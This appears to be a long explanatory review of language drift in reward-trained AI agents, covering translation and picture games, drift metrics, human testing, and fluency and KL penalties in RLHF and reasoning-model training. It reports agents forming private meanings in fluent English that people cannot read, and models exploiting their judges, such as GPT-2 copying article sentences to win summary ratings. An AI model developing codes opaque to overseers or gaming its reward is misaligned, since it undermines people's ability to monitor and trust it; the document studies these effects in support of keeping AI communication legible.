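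In the frozen control, training only the German translator raised the German score by 6.1 points, about three quarters of the total gain, without any drift. The agents had learned from talks and now had to handle captions, so much of the improvement probably came from the second agent learning how people write German captions. Letting the first agent learn as well raised the German score by another 2.1 points but lowered the English score by 14.8. The 2.1-point gain is uncertain because the unconstrained German score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.5.

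When Lu and colleagues repeated the game with a different way of training the speaker, keeping the speaker frozen achieved a smaller share of the gain. The German improved by 5.3 points with the English translator frozen. With both agents learning, the German improved by 11.3 points, but the English fell by 10.2. So letting the speaker adapt may help a good deal. Lu and colleagues also tested a method in which a copy of the speaker repeatedly imitates a newly trained version for a limited time. This improved the German by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level, so the speaker could learn useful things without drifting from English.

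### Is the new language more efficient?

The translation experiments support the claim that agents' private codes are opaque much better than the claim that they are efficient. Still, a popular explanation for drift is that machines find a more efficient code than English. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), for example, summarises earlier work by calling the private protocols of such agents "efficient but opaque". It proposes certifying shared terms instead of translating these codes afterwards.

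The evidence suggests that training for success makes the language less efficient, if "efficient" means short. Lee and colleagues found that their speaker had no incentive to end a sentence and kept sending the same word, so they capped each English message at the length of the French original. Even with the cap, captions averaged about 14 tokens both before and after the joint training, but more of the tokens were repeats afterward, and the average number of different tokens fell from 12.0 to 9.2. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the English score fell by 10.2 points without such a cap and 6.0 with it, so excess length was part of the drift.

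The drifted code was more efficient than the frozen speaker in the sense that it did better at the task, but the frozen speaker couldn't learn anything about captions. A better comparison is with a speaker that learns while something keeps its language close to English. Lu and colleagues' method did slightly better than unconstrained training on this test. In the original experiment, adding rewards for fluency and for matching the photograph raised the German score to about 28, well above the unconstrained pair's 24.51. In these experiments, training happened to end in drift, although better solutions existed in language much closer to English.

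The explanation holds in a narrower sense. A drifted message can be easier for one listener to use, and reward training will produce such messages whether or not they would suit other listeners. Codes can also become efficient in the ordinary sense when training penalizes long messages, as Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment showed.

Current models provide similar evidence, although their codes come from instructions and experience rather than changes to their weights. The agents treating the fictional alien kept to English when they had plenty of time, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that weaker open-weight models failed to invent codes even under time pressure. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models describe one of ten pictures to a partner. OpenAI's GPT-4o often invented a word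 when it was limited to one, but almost never when it was allowed two. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to guess, while others, such as "Zylo", are not.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to develop a concise language of its own. On pictures of flags, with about ten characters per description, its partner chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of the same length. The invented language also did better on photographs, but not consistently on computer-generated scenes of geometric objects. A partner that took the messages for ordinary English scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the geometric scenes. When GPT-4o could use up to 100 words of ordinary English, its partner identified 97% of the flags. The invented language was useful only because the messages had to be short, so a developer who penalizes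 agents for every token adds an incentive to abandon English that the translation agents didn't have.

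## Measuring whether the language is still human

Lee and colleagues could compare each message in their translation game with a human version, but most developers don't have one. They have the messages, the task score and perhaps the things the messages describe. In their 2020 picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues worked out how much drift a developer can detect from this information, and compared the results with how well people understood the messages.

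The game uses 10,000 synthetic cartoon scenes, many of them showing two children called Mike and Jenny. Each scene has about six captions written by people, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear". The researchers put together 1,000 easy pairs of a target and a distractor, and 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the two pictures are more alike. All the scores below are for difficult pairs.

The imitator only learned to write captions. The scratch speaker invented a code from 100 symbols that had no meaning at the start. The reward-tuned speaker began as an imitator and then trained by REINFORCE to help its listener, with no penalty for leaving English. The mixed speaker learned from captions and rewards at the same time, with the captions given a tenth of the weight. Each speaker played first with its partner, the listener it had trained with, and then with people, who made 400 judgements per speaker.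 They saw messages from several similar speakers mixed together, so they couldn't get used to one speaker's habits.

| Speaker | Success with partner | Success with people | Log probability of message | Log probability given the picture | Word overlap with captions | Three-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Scratch | 0.98 | 0.50 | – | – | – | – |
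| Reward-tuned | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Mixed | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The speaker trained from scratch did best with its partner, but people who read its messages scored 0.5, the same as guessing between two pictures. Reward tuning raised another speaker's success with its partner from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered its success with people from 0.78 to 0.62.

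Guessing makes the loss in understanding look smaller than it is. If people always pick correctly when they understand a message and guess at random between the two options when they don't, the share of messages they understand is twice their score minus 1. On this assumption, people understood 56% of the imitator's messages and 24% of the reward-tuned speaker's.

### Structural drift: is it still English?

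Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three types. They measure structural drift, the loss of grammar and fluency, by the log probability of a message under a language model that hasn't seen the picture. For one scene, the reward-tuned speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Its messages had an average log probability of −442, compared with −8.63 for the imitator's.

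This measure is easy to compute because it needs only the messages and a language model. But it adds up the log probabilities of the words, so a long message scores lower than an equally fluent short one. A developer comparing speakers whose messages differ in length should divide the total by the number of words, which amounts to using perplexity.

Fluency also has little to do with truth. The imitator had the best fluency score of all the speakers, yet it wrote "mike is wearing a hat" about a scene in which Jenny was wearing it. In a more extreme example from Lee and colleagues, an agent that has to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion" sends "democracy is a political system". People did better, at 0.86, with a slightly less fluent speaker than with the imitator. That speaker used the reward only to choose among the imitator's sentences, and its messages had a log probability of −10.02.

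### Semantic drift: is it true of the picture?

Semantic drift occurs when a model's sentences stop being literally true of what they describe. One speaker in the picture game wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that the speaker occasionally used "tree" to mean the ground. This speaker, too, could only choose among sentences the imitator had produced. So a reward can give a word a new meaning by favouring some of a model's mistakes.

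The researchers measured semantic drift in two ways. The first is the log probability of the message under a captioning model that sees the target picture. If the model has learned that people don't call the ground a tree, "the tent is in the tree" should get a low score. Bad grammar also lowers the score, because a garbled sentence is an improbable caption for any picture. Much of the reward-tuned speaker's score of −279.55 must therefore come from garbled phrases such as "camping camping".

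Subtracting the structural score from the semantic one gives a rough way to separate the two. The result shows how much the picture raises the log probability of the message. For the imitator it is +0.91, so its messages fit their pictures better than they fit English captions in general. For the mixed speaker it is −1.59, so the picture makes its messages less probable. (The two scores come from different models, so small differences mean little.)

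The other measure, word overlap, is the share of a message's words that also appear in human captions of the same picture, excluding common words such as "the". It ignores word order. The mixed speaker's word overlap was higher than the imitator's, even though it wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent". Counting runs of three words exposes this problem, because the mixed speaker's overlap falls to 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the imitator. Both versions also lower a speaker's score for mentioning something true that no caption writer mentioned.

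Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether these measures predict which individual messages people understand. For each of nine speakers, they compared the scores of messages that people interpreted correctly with the scores of messages that people got wrong. Word overlap differed significantly for six of the speakers, and the structural score for three. The log probability given the picture did not differ significantly for any. This is awkward for developers, because word overlap requires human captions of the test pictures, whereas a captioning model can compute the log probability for messages about new pictures.

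Later researchers have tried to measure changes in vocabulary directly. Carmeli and colleagues count invented words by looking up each word in a dictionary database and then in the vocabulary of a language-processing program. In GPT-4o's concise language, 91% of the words were new by this test. The test would identify "Zylo" as invented but would miss "tree" for ground, or "punk" for child in the translation game, because those are real words used with the wrong meanings.

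*NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) compares the prototype of each word, the typical thing it names, in the agents' language and in human language. If people's typical "cup" has a handle and the agents' is a bowl, the distance between the two prototypes is large even though the word is ordinary English. The agents learned human words by imitation and then adapted them through rewards, as in the picture game. After reward training, the distance from human prototypes rose sharply in every condition. The vocabulary as a whole still became more human in some respects, as it was varied and the agents adapted their words to the context. So a language can have human-like statistics while its individual words move away from their human meanings.

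### Pragmatic drift: do people understand what the partner understands?

A person can read a fluent, true message and still not know which picture to choose. Pragmatic drift is a gap between how partner agents and people understand the same message. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by subtracting success with people from success with the training partner. The gap is 0.48 for the scratch speaker, 0.20 for the reward-tuned speaker and 0.23 for the mixed speaker.

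A speaker could drift into some private meanings and still have a gap of zero, because people read English better than a small network does. When a speaker sent human captions chosen at random, its partner picked correctly 74% of the time and people 81%, a gap of −0.07 with no private code. The measure works best as a comparison with human-written messages, and it needs a task with a known right answer.

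Because bad English also confuses people, the researchers designed a test that ruled it out. They let the speaker send only captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and described the target correctly. The reward could change only which caption the speaker chose. The researchers then let the reward change more of both agents, in particular the vision networks that turn each picture into numbers.

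| What the researchers let the reward change in the agents' choice and vision | Success with partner | Success with people | Partner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Choice of caption and speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Choice of caption and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The listener's language network learned from the games in all three versions. As training reached more of the agents, they understood each other better, while people did slightly worse with the same kind of messages.

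In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so the person had to guess, but the speaker's partner agent picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as "Mike has a yellow hat" or even "the target has darker pixels".

Agents need only two captions for a code like this. Suppose Mike has a hat and Jenny is sitting down in both pictures, but one picture is brighter. The agents could use "Mike has a hat" for the brighter picture and "Jenny is sitting" for the darker one. They would win every round, while people would have to guess and would win half. Because people wrote both captions, the messages would get good structural and semantic scores and overlap perfectly with human captions. None of these measures depends on the distractor, so none can show that a true sentence fails to distinguish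 the pictures.

### How firm are the numbers?

The partner in the "Mike has a hat" round had an even chance of guessing right, so luck could explain that result. The totals are better evidence, but they also have sampling error. With 400 judgements, a score of 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about ±5.5 points. The reward-tuned speaker's 16-point loss with people is much larger than that.

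The results of the caption test are closer. If each version received 400 judgements, the fall from 0.92 to 0.88 with people has a margin of about 4 points, so it could just about be chance. Lazaridou and colleagues give the first version's score as 0.93 elsewhere in the paper. The partner's final lead of 8 points is less likely to be chance, since its margin is about 3.5 points if the partner played all 1,000 difficult pairs.

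Better vision could explain part of the partner's improvement, since the researchers were training the vision networks, but it is unlikely to explain the partner's lead over people. To beat people while taking the captions literally, a listener would have to understand plain English better than they do, and the agents' listeners generally did worse than people on human captions. The test is good evidence that private meanings can develop in true, fluent English, but weaker evidence about how much they harm communication with people. The margins don't account for differences between training runs, which the paper doesn't report.

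### Testing with a fixed listener

These results suggest that developers can use success with the training partner to check that the reward is working, but not as evidence that people will understand the messages. While they are still changing the system, they can test it with little effort on a fixed listener. They should then run a final test with people who have never interacted with it.

Lazaridou and colleagues trained their fixed listener on human captions chosen to share as few words as possible with the distractor's captions. This listener's score was within 5 points of people's for eight of the nine speakers that wrote their own English and had trained with other listeners. The exception, a reward-tuned speaker penalized for moving away from the imitator's language, scored 0.77 with the fixed listener and 0.69 with people. The fixed listener also scored 5 to 9 points lower than people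 on human captions.

Developers should keep the listener used for testing out of training. One speaker that chose among the imitator's sentences scored 0.81 with both the fixed listener and people when it trained with a different listener. When it trained with the fixed listener, it scored 0.93 with that listener and 0.86 with people. This training may have slightly improved its score with people, but the speaker also learned to suit the fixed listener, so its score with that listener overstated how well it did with people.

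Today a developer would probably use a general model as the fixed listener, and the choice of model matters. Carmeli and colleagues had GPT-4o describe flags, then asked another copy of GPT-4o and 15 people to pick each described flag from a set of ten. With ordinary English descriptions of up to five words, the model scored 0.97 and the people 0.85. With single words from the concise language, which neither the model nor the people had learned, the model scored 0.71 and the people 0.43. A copy of the speaker is therefore a poor substitute for a human listener, even when the two haven't been trained together. Four different models averaged 0.47 on the single words, close to the human score, but individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.71.

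A model from another company can also underestimate how well people would understand a message. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two players match pictures of baskets. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets, people placed 85% of them correctly in the first round. Pairs made up of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 placed only 25% or 33% correctly, depending on which model gave the descriptions, though the researchers ran each combination at most twice. So a developer should first test any model that stands in for human readers on messages for which human results already exist. Tests of reasoning traces use outside readers in a similar way. Sullivan and Koller, for example, had other models guess a model's answer from part of its trace.

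### Testing with people

Human judgements are expensive, and a test can need many of them. To measure the difference between two speakers with success rates near 0.8 to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs about 1,400 judgements for each. The test should also include human-written messages, so that the developer can tell whether a low success rate comes from bad language or a difficult task.

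People develop private meanings too. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who start with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and end up saying "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. An outsider might not know which shape the players mean, but a language isn't inhuman just because strangers don't understand a message in it. A developer also needs to test, over several rounds with the same person, whether that person can learn the system's expressions by talking with it.

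Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran such a test with tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. Players took turns describing ten figures over 50 rounds, and learned after each round whether the choice was right. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% accuracy. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99%, so they too were learning from their shared history. Mixed pairs began at 54% and reached only about 70%.

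When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies such as "leaping dancer", its messages in mixed pairs became about as short as those in human pairs. Its partners then took it for a human 59% of the time, but the mixed pairs were still clearly less accurate than human ones, so wordiness doesn't fully explain the difference. Sounding human is evidently easier than being understood, which means a developer can't replace a comprehension test with a rating of how natural the messages sound.

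In that game, each player both described and chose, so the result doesn't show whether people misunderstood GPT-5 or GPT-5 misunderstood people. Zeng and colleagues kept the roles fixed and tested all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 described, accuracy fell by about 5 points a round with another copy listening and by about 15 with a person listening. A one-round test would have missed most of this difference.

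Some of the fall occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which had nothing to do with the meaning of words. But the listening copy occasionally chose the right basket after a wrong description, much as the partner in the picture game decoded "Mike has a hat". Only 17 pairs combined a GPT-5.2 speaker with a human listener, so the exact slopes are uncertain. The researchers also hadn't trained the model for this game, so a gap between agents and people doesn't show that reward training on the task caused it.

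Shared wording is also weak evidence that two agents have made a private agreement. Wang and colleagues found that about 98% of turns between GPT-5 agents in a tangram game contained wording that both partners used. The figure was still about 98% when they matched rounds from different pairs describing the same shape, so that the agents being compared had never talked to each other. Among people, about 20% of turns contained shared wording, and almost none did when the researchers matched strangers. The agents' wording overlapped because they had a common vocabulary and wrote very long descriptions. This control can detect agreements about which words to use, but not private meanings attached to words that every agent uses.

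People can understand a message and still find it tiresome to read. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained speakers in simulated games, then tested them on newly recruited people and recorded how long each person took to choose. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate than one trained for both success and brevity, but its messages were much longer and people responded more slowly. The speaker trained for both shortened its descriptions of photographs by 41% over a game, while its success rose by about 15%. People could follow the conventions it formed, and by the fourth description of a photograph they were responding 52% faster.

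Vaduguru and colleagues also counted how many new words a speaker introduced each time it described the same picture. A low count can mean the speaker has settled on an expression. But the speaker trained only for success got a low count by repeating its long messages, so the count is meaningful only alongside message length. When the researchers replaced the people with GPT-5-mini, they saw similar trends in accuracy and length, which suggests this model would be a reasonable fixed listener for photographs.

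In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements to predict where a listener would look after each word. They then trained speaker models with rewards for the words that brought this simulated gaze to the target. With real people, the best of these speakers reached 80.0% success and the shortest messages averaged 4.0 words, while the original model reached 75.2% with 15.4 words. Speakers trained with ordinary simulated listeners reached up to 86%, but used as many as 24.4 words. A developer who tracked real listeners' eyes could also find the word at which a listener understood the message, or see that the listener was still looking back and forth between two pictures when it ended.

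## Adding a fluency score or a KL penalty to the reward

Nothing rewarded the agents of 2017 for sticking to English, so an obvious remedy is to reward them for it. Developers do this in two ways, both of which include a measure of drift in the reward.

The first is a fluency score, also called a language-model prior:

reward = r(m) + β · ln p_LM(m)

Here r(m) is the task reward for a message *m*, and p_LM(m) is the probability of that message under a separate language model, which developers train on human text and then leave unchanged. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the second term is a penalty that grows as the message becomes less likely. β sets the size of this penalty relative to the task reward. At β = 0.1, a message that is ten times less probable than another needs 0.23 more task reward to get the same total reward.

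The second is the KL penalty:

objective = average r(m) − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The original model is a frozen copy that developers make before reward training starts. The training program subtracts β · ln(π(m)/π₀(m)) from each message's reward, where π(m) is the message's probability under the trained model and π₀(m) is its probability under the original. The KL penalty is the average of these amounts over the trained model's own messages. If training has raised a message's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the ratio is 500, and with β = 0.1 the program subtracts 0.62.

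Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward is the same as adding β · ln π₀(m), a fluency score computed with the original model, and −β · ln π(m), an entropy bonus. With a fluency score alone, the best policy is still to always send the message with the highest sum of reward and fluency score.

A general language model scores the message alone, whereas the original translator or captioner also takes the French sentence or the picture as input. A KL penalty toward the original model can therefore discourage a fluent sentence that would be an odd description of the picture.

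### What the penalty leads to

For any one situation, a simple formula gives the best possible model under the KL penalty:

π*(m) = π₀(m) · exp(r(m)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(m) · exp(r(m)/β) over all messages, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(m) = β ln(π*(m)/π₀(m)) + β ln Z. After substituting this for r(m) in the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel:

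objective = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence in the second term is zero, which happens when the trained model matches π* exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The original model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) measures the fit. In the paper's example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the original model's distribution of texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

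A developer could produce the same distribution with a filter, by drawing messages from the original model and keeping each one with probability exp((r(m) − best reward)/β). The filter always keeps messages with the best reward and keeps others less often the lower their reward.

Suppose a speaker and its partner have learned together in a picture game. The partner sometimes misreads accurate English, but it always understands certain fluent sentences that have a private meaning between the two, as "Mike has a hat" may have had. It also understands some gibberish. The table shows the result of applying the filter to 1,000 messages from the original model, with invented numbers and β = 0.1.

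| Message | Original probability | Reward | Messages that survive | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate English | 0.60 | 0.8 | 81 of 600 | 0.17 |
| Fluent English with a private meaning | 0.39 | 1.0 | 390 of 390 | 0.81 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 0.02 |

Accurate English falls short of the best reward by 0.2, so it is kept with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. Gibberish and the private code earn the same reward, so at the optimum for any β above zero, the odds between them stay at 1 to 39, as before training. Without a penalty, the training objective would not favor either one.

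The penalty does much less to preserve accurate English, which falls from 60% of messages to 17%. The private code consists of sentences that the original model already wrote often, so using them more adds little to the penalty. The whole change incurs a penalty of 0.04 and raises the average reward from 0.88 to 0.97. A fluency score from a judge with the same probabilities would do worse. The totals would be 0.75 for accurate English, 0.91 for the private code and 0.54 for gibberish, so the highest-scoring speaker would use the private code every time.

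A stronger penalty raises the share of accurate English, which reaches 55% of messages at β = 1, but no value of β can raise it above the original 60%, because the other two earn higher rewards. The protection against gibberish also depends on the rewards. If gibberish earned 2 instead of 1, it would outnumber the private code by about 565 to 1 at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues point out that the Bayesian view separates two failures of training. The developer may have specified the wrong target distribution, or training may not have reached the right one. The private code results from a wrong target, so training that gets closer to the optimum makes it worse. They also admit that their view offers little guidance on choosing β.

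### Fluency and pictures in the translation game

Lee and colleagues tested the fluency score in their translation game. The agent that writes the English received its task reward plus β times the log probability of its message under a language model. The researchers compared language models trained on Wikipedia articles, on two collections of photo captions, and on all of these together.

The researchers also tried grounding, which ties a message to something outside the conversation so that its literal meaning can be checked. Neither translator sees the photographs that the captions describe. A separate model had learned from human captions to match sentences with photographs. The researchers rewarded the first translator when this model could match its English to the right photograph.

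| Text the language model learned from | English BLEU with fluency score | English BLEU with fluency score and pictures | German BLEU with fluency score | German BLEU with fluency score and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (WikiText103) | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| Photo captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Photo captions (Flickr30k) | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
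| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Without either constraint, the agents scored 12.38 in English and 24.51 in German. Adding the fluency score therefore recovered most of the loss in English and improved the German as well. No version regained the original English score of 27.18, but Lee and colleagues used the German score to decide when to stop training, so they weren't selecting for the best English.

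A fluency score favours English that resembles the judge's training text. A judge trained on captions worked better than one trained on Wikipedia, and adding Wikipedia to the captions made the English score worse. The speaker's most frequent words came to include quotation marks, which are common in many language-modelling collections but rare in captions.

The fluency score also rewarded the speaker for leaving out words, especially unusual ones, because each word lowers a message's total log probability. For the old man in a black jacket, the speaker with a fluency score wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which omits the colour. It described an American football player as "a player of white and red". On the separate test with sentences from talks, the speaker reproduced 32% of the adjectives in the human translation with no constraint, 21% with the fluency score and 33%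 when the reward also included pictures.

The agent with only a fluency score wrote slightly more probable English, according to the language model, than the agent that also had pictures. But the fluency-only agent had a lower BLEU score, so it had lost some of the content while gaining fluency.

In Lee and colleagues' invented example, an agent sends "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. If its partner shares that private meaning, the sentence earns the full task reward and a good fluency score. A model that matches captions to photographs would score the sentence as a poor match for a picture of elephants, so grounding removes the incentive to send it. With both the fluency and grounding constraints, the agent sends "a pair of elephants and a large feline", which is true but would also be true of two elephants and a tiger.

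Real agents showed a milder version of this problem when they gave "punk" a private meaning. Lee and colleagues found such swaps of meaning mostly in agents without constraints, less often in agents with a fluency score, and not at all in agents that also had pictures.

Adding pictures without a fluency score did little for the English, which scored only 14.20 BLEU. With a fluency score, pictures added between 1.1 and 2.0 points. Those gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation as high as 1.9 over three runs. The researchers report statistically significant differences, but their test compared sentences from only one run of each version. Better evidence is that adding pictures raised the English score in all five comparisons, including the one without a fluency score.

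Grounding needs something outside the conversation to check against, which a negotiation or a chain of reasoning often doesn't provide. It also can't detect a private meaning in a true sentence such as "Mike has a hat".

### The KL penalty in the picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained their reward-tuned speaker with a KL penalty, which almost eliminated the structural drift. The average log probability of a message rose from −442 to −11.75, compared with −8.63 for the original captioner. Word overlap with human captions rose from 0.33 to 0.70, close to the captioner's 0.73.

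The formula suggests why this was easy. The reward was 1 for a correct choice by the listener and −1 for a wrong one, so the rewards for two messages could differ by at most 2 points. A captioning model that saw the picture gave the unpenalized speaker's messages an average log probability of about −280. If the original captioner gives such a message a similar probability and the trained speaker sends it habitually, the penalty at β = 0.1 is about 28 points.

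People's understanding improved much less. They picked the right picture 62% of the time without the penalty, 69% with it, and 78% when the messages came from the captioner that had never trained on the game. After correction for guessing, these scores mean that people understood about 38% of the penalized speaker's messages, compared with 56% of the captioner's. The 7-point improvement from the penalty is barely larger than its margin of error, but the 9-point gap between the penalized speaker and the captioner is more certain.

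In one example, the penalized speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but false. Its messages were somewhat less probable given the picture than the captioner's, at −10.78 compared with −7.72. The penalty limited the semantic drift, but the speaker still made more of these mistakes than the captioner, and people did worse because of them.

The speaker was also only slightly more successful with its training partner than the captioner was, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.77. One reason is that this speaker saw only the target picture and not the distractor, so it couldn't choose a caption that distinguished the two. It therefore had little useful to learn from reward training, and a speaker that saw both pictures might have made better use of the penalty.

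Changing the listener made some difference. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the same kind of speaker with the fixed listener, people chose correctly 75% of the time. A fixed listener changes which messages earn the reward, whereas the KL penalty only changes how far training moves the speaker from the captioner. Even with both, the speaker did no better with people than the captioner did without reward training.

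### Training from human preferences

The KL penalty, which came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, became much better known through a method in which people supply the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used its predictions to train GPT-2.

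Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for including a KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it stops the model from moving too far from the kind of text in the reward model's training data. When GPT-2 had to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the penalty was also part of the task definition. The researchers asked people to judge the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

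Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2 without a KL penalty, rewarding it for text that a classifier of Amazon reviews rated as positive. For three different story openings, the model produced the same continuation, an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" On average, the classifier rated the model's texts as 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding only an entropy bonus made the continuations more varied, but they were still gibberish. Korbak and colleagues call the loss of variety distribution collapse. They argue that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the best way to maximize an average reward is to write only the texts that score highest.

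Ziegler and colleagues found that the same β could produce quite different amounts of drift in different runs. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and had the training program adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. For cheerful stories the target was 10, over continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the original, so even a model that still writes fluently can have changed a great deal. They also derived a formula for the optimal model and found that theirs was well short of it after two million practice continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

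The KL penalty didn't prevent the model from exploiting its judges while writing good English. When Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgements to train GPT-2 to summarize news articles, it copied 98% of its sentences from the articles. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers suspect that the judges checked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent and usually true, so neither a fluency score nor a KL penalty would do much to discourage them.

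Later work treated the penalty mainly as protection against errors in the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), weakening the penalty improved summaries at first and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the best results with a penalty coefficient around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor results with 0 and 2. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), weakening the penalty did less harm with a larger reward model than with a smaller one, which fits this view.

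A KL penalty may have much the same effect as ending training sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) scores models with both the reward model they were trained on and a "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. At any distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only made the model stop improving earlier. The paper warns that this may depend on the training settings. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't rely on the penalty to choose the better of two equally distant models, which is also the weakness in the invented example.

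### Reasoning models that train without it

In training for mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer, so there may be no reward model for the KL penalty to protect. Several developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, excludes it on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning traces has to move far from its starting point anyway. A model trained with DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a DeepSeek model of the same size. The paper attributes the improvement over its own baseline to other changes, so the result doesn't show that removing the penalty helped.

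DAPO still limits how fast a model changes. It stops increasing a word's probability once the word is 28% more likely than at the start of the current round. But the next round starts from the new probability, so the limit doesn't keep the model close to its original language. A word could go from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds.

Others have dropped the penalty for different reasons. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs, and sets β to zero because the penalty would discourage the model from trying things the original rarely does, such as answering at once. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because its developers couldn't fit both the trained model and the frozen original into the memory of their two processors.

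The KL penalty seems to matter little for accuracy in some settings. In a test with a small Qwen model, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports average accuracy of 53.4% on mathematics problems with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) found more of a trade-off in models that reason about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and was ahead at most stages of training, but its reasoning later declined. The penalized model improved steadily and did better on general tests throughout.

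Some recipes keep a weak penalty. *RynnBrain* (2026), a family of models for reasoning about the physical world, uses a coefficient of 0.02. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tests rewards based on a model's own certainty. These rewards can make the model increasingly certain and its outputs less varied, and the paper found that a coefficient of 0.005 slowed this down. In a small experiment on addition, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakened the penalty where the original model was uncertain about the next token, and got better results than with the ordinary penalty. This version might suit readable reasoning, since it would allow new ideas while protecting the predictable parts of a sentence, but the experiment tested accuracy on addition, not readability.

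These papers justify their choices by accuracy, exploration, stability or memory, and rarely mention readability. *DAPO* does report that very long traces often contained gibberish and repeated words. It gave every token the same weight, regardless of the length of its trace, so that training would discourage such passages more strongly. DeepSeek addressed readability more directly by rewarding the model for keeping a trace in one language.

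The optimal formula suggests that developers may be giving up more than they need to. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the original model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. With β = 0.1, the optimal model solves it 99.96% of the time. Among the traces that lead to the right answer, each keeps the same odds relative to the others as before, so the penalty allows nearly perfect accuracy in the original model's own language. (Actual training methods rescale the rewards, so the figures are only a guide.)

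The argument for dropping the penalty is stronger for problems that the original model almost never solves. If the original model succeeds once in a million attempts, the optimal model with β = 0.1 succeeds only about 2% of the time. Halving β raises this to 99.8%, so a weak penalty can still allow success. But training first has to find one of those rare successes, and a penalty on unusual behaviour may make that harder.

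Sullivan and Koller are more pessimistic. They prove that for any limit on language drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without harming performance. But their proof uses the human-first measure of drift and applies it to the answer as well as the trace. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift by this measure, however readable its reasoning is.

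Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof could come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that reasons like them but answers correctly must be using their words to mean something else. That would follow if all human reasoning about the problem led to a wrong answer, but if a few people reason correctly, a model can learn to write as they do.

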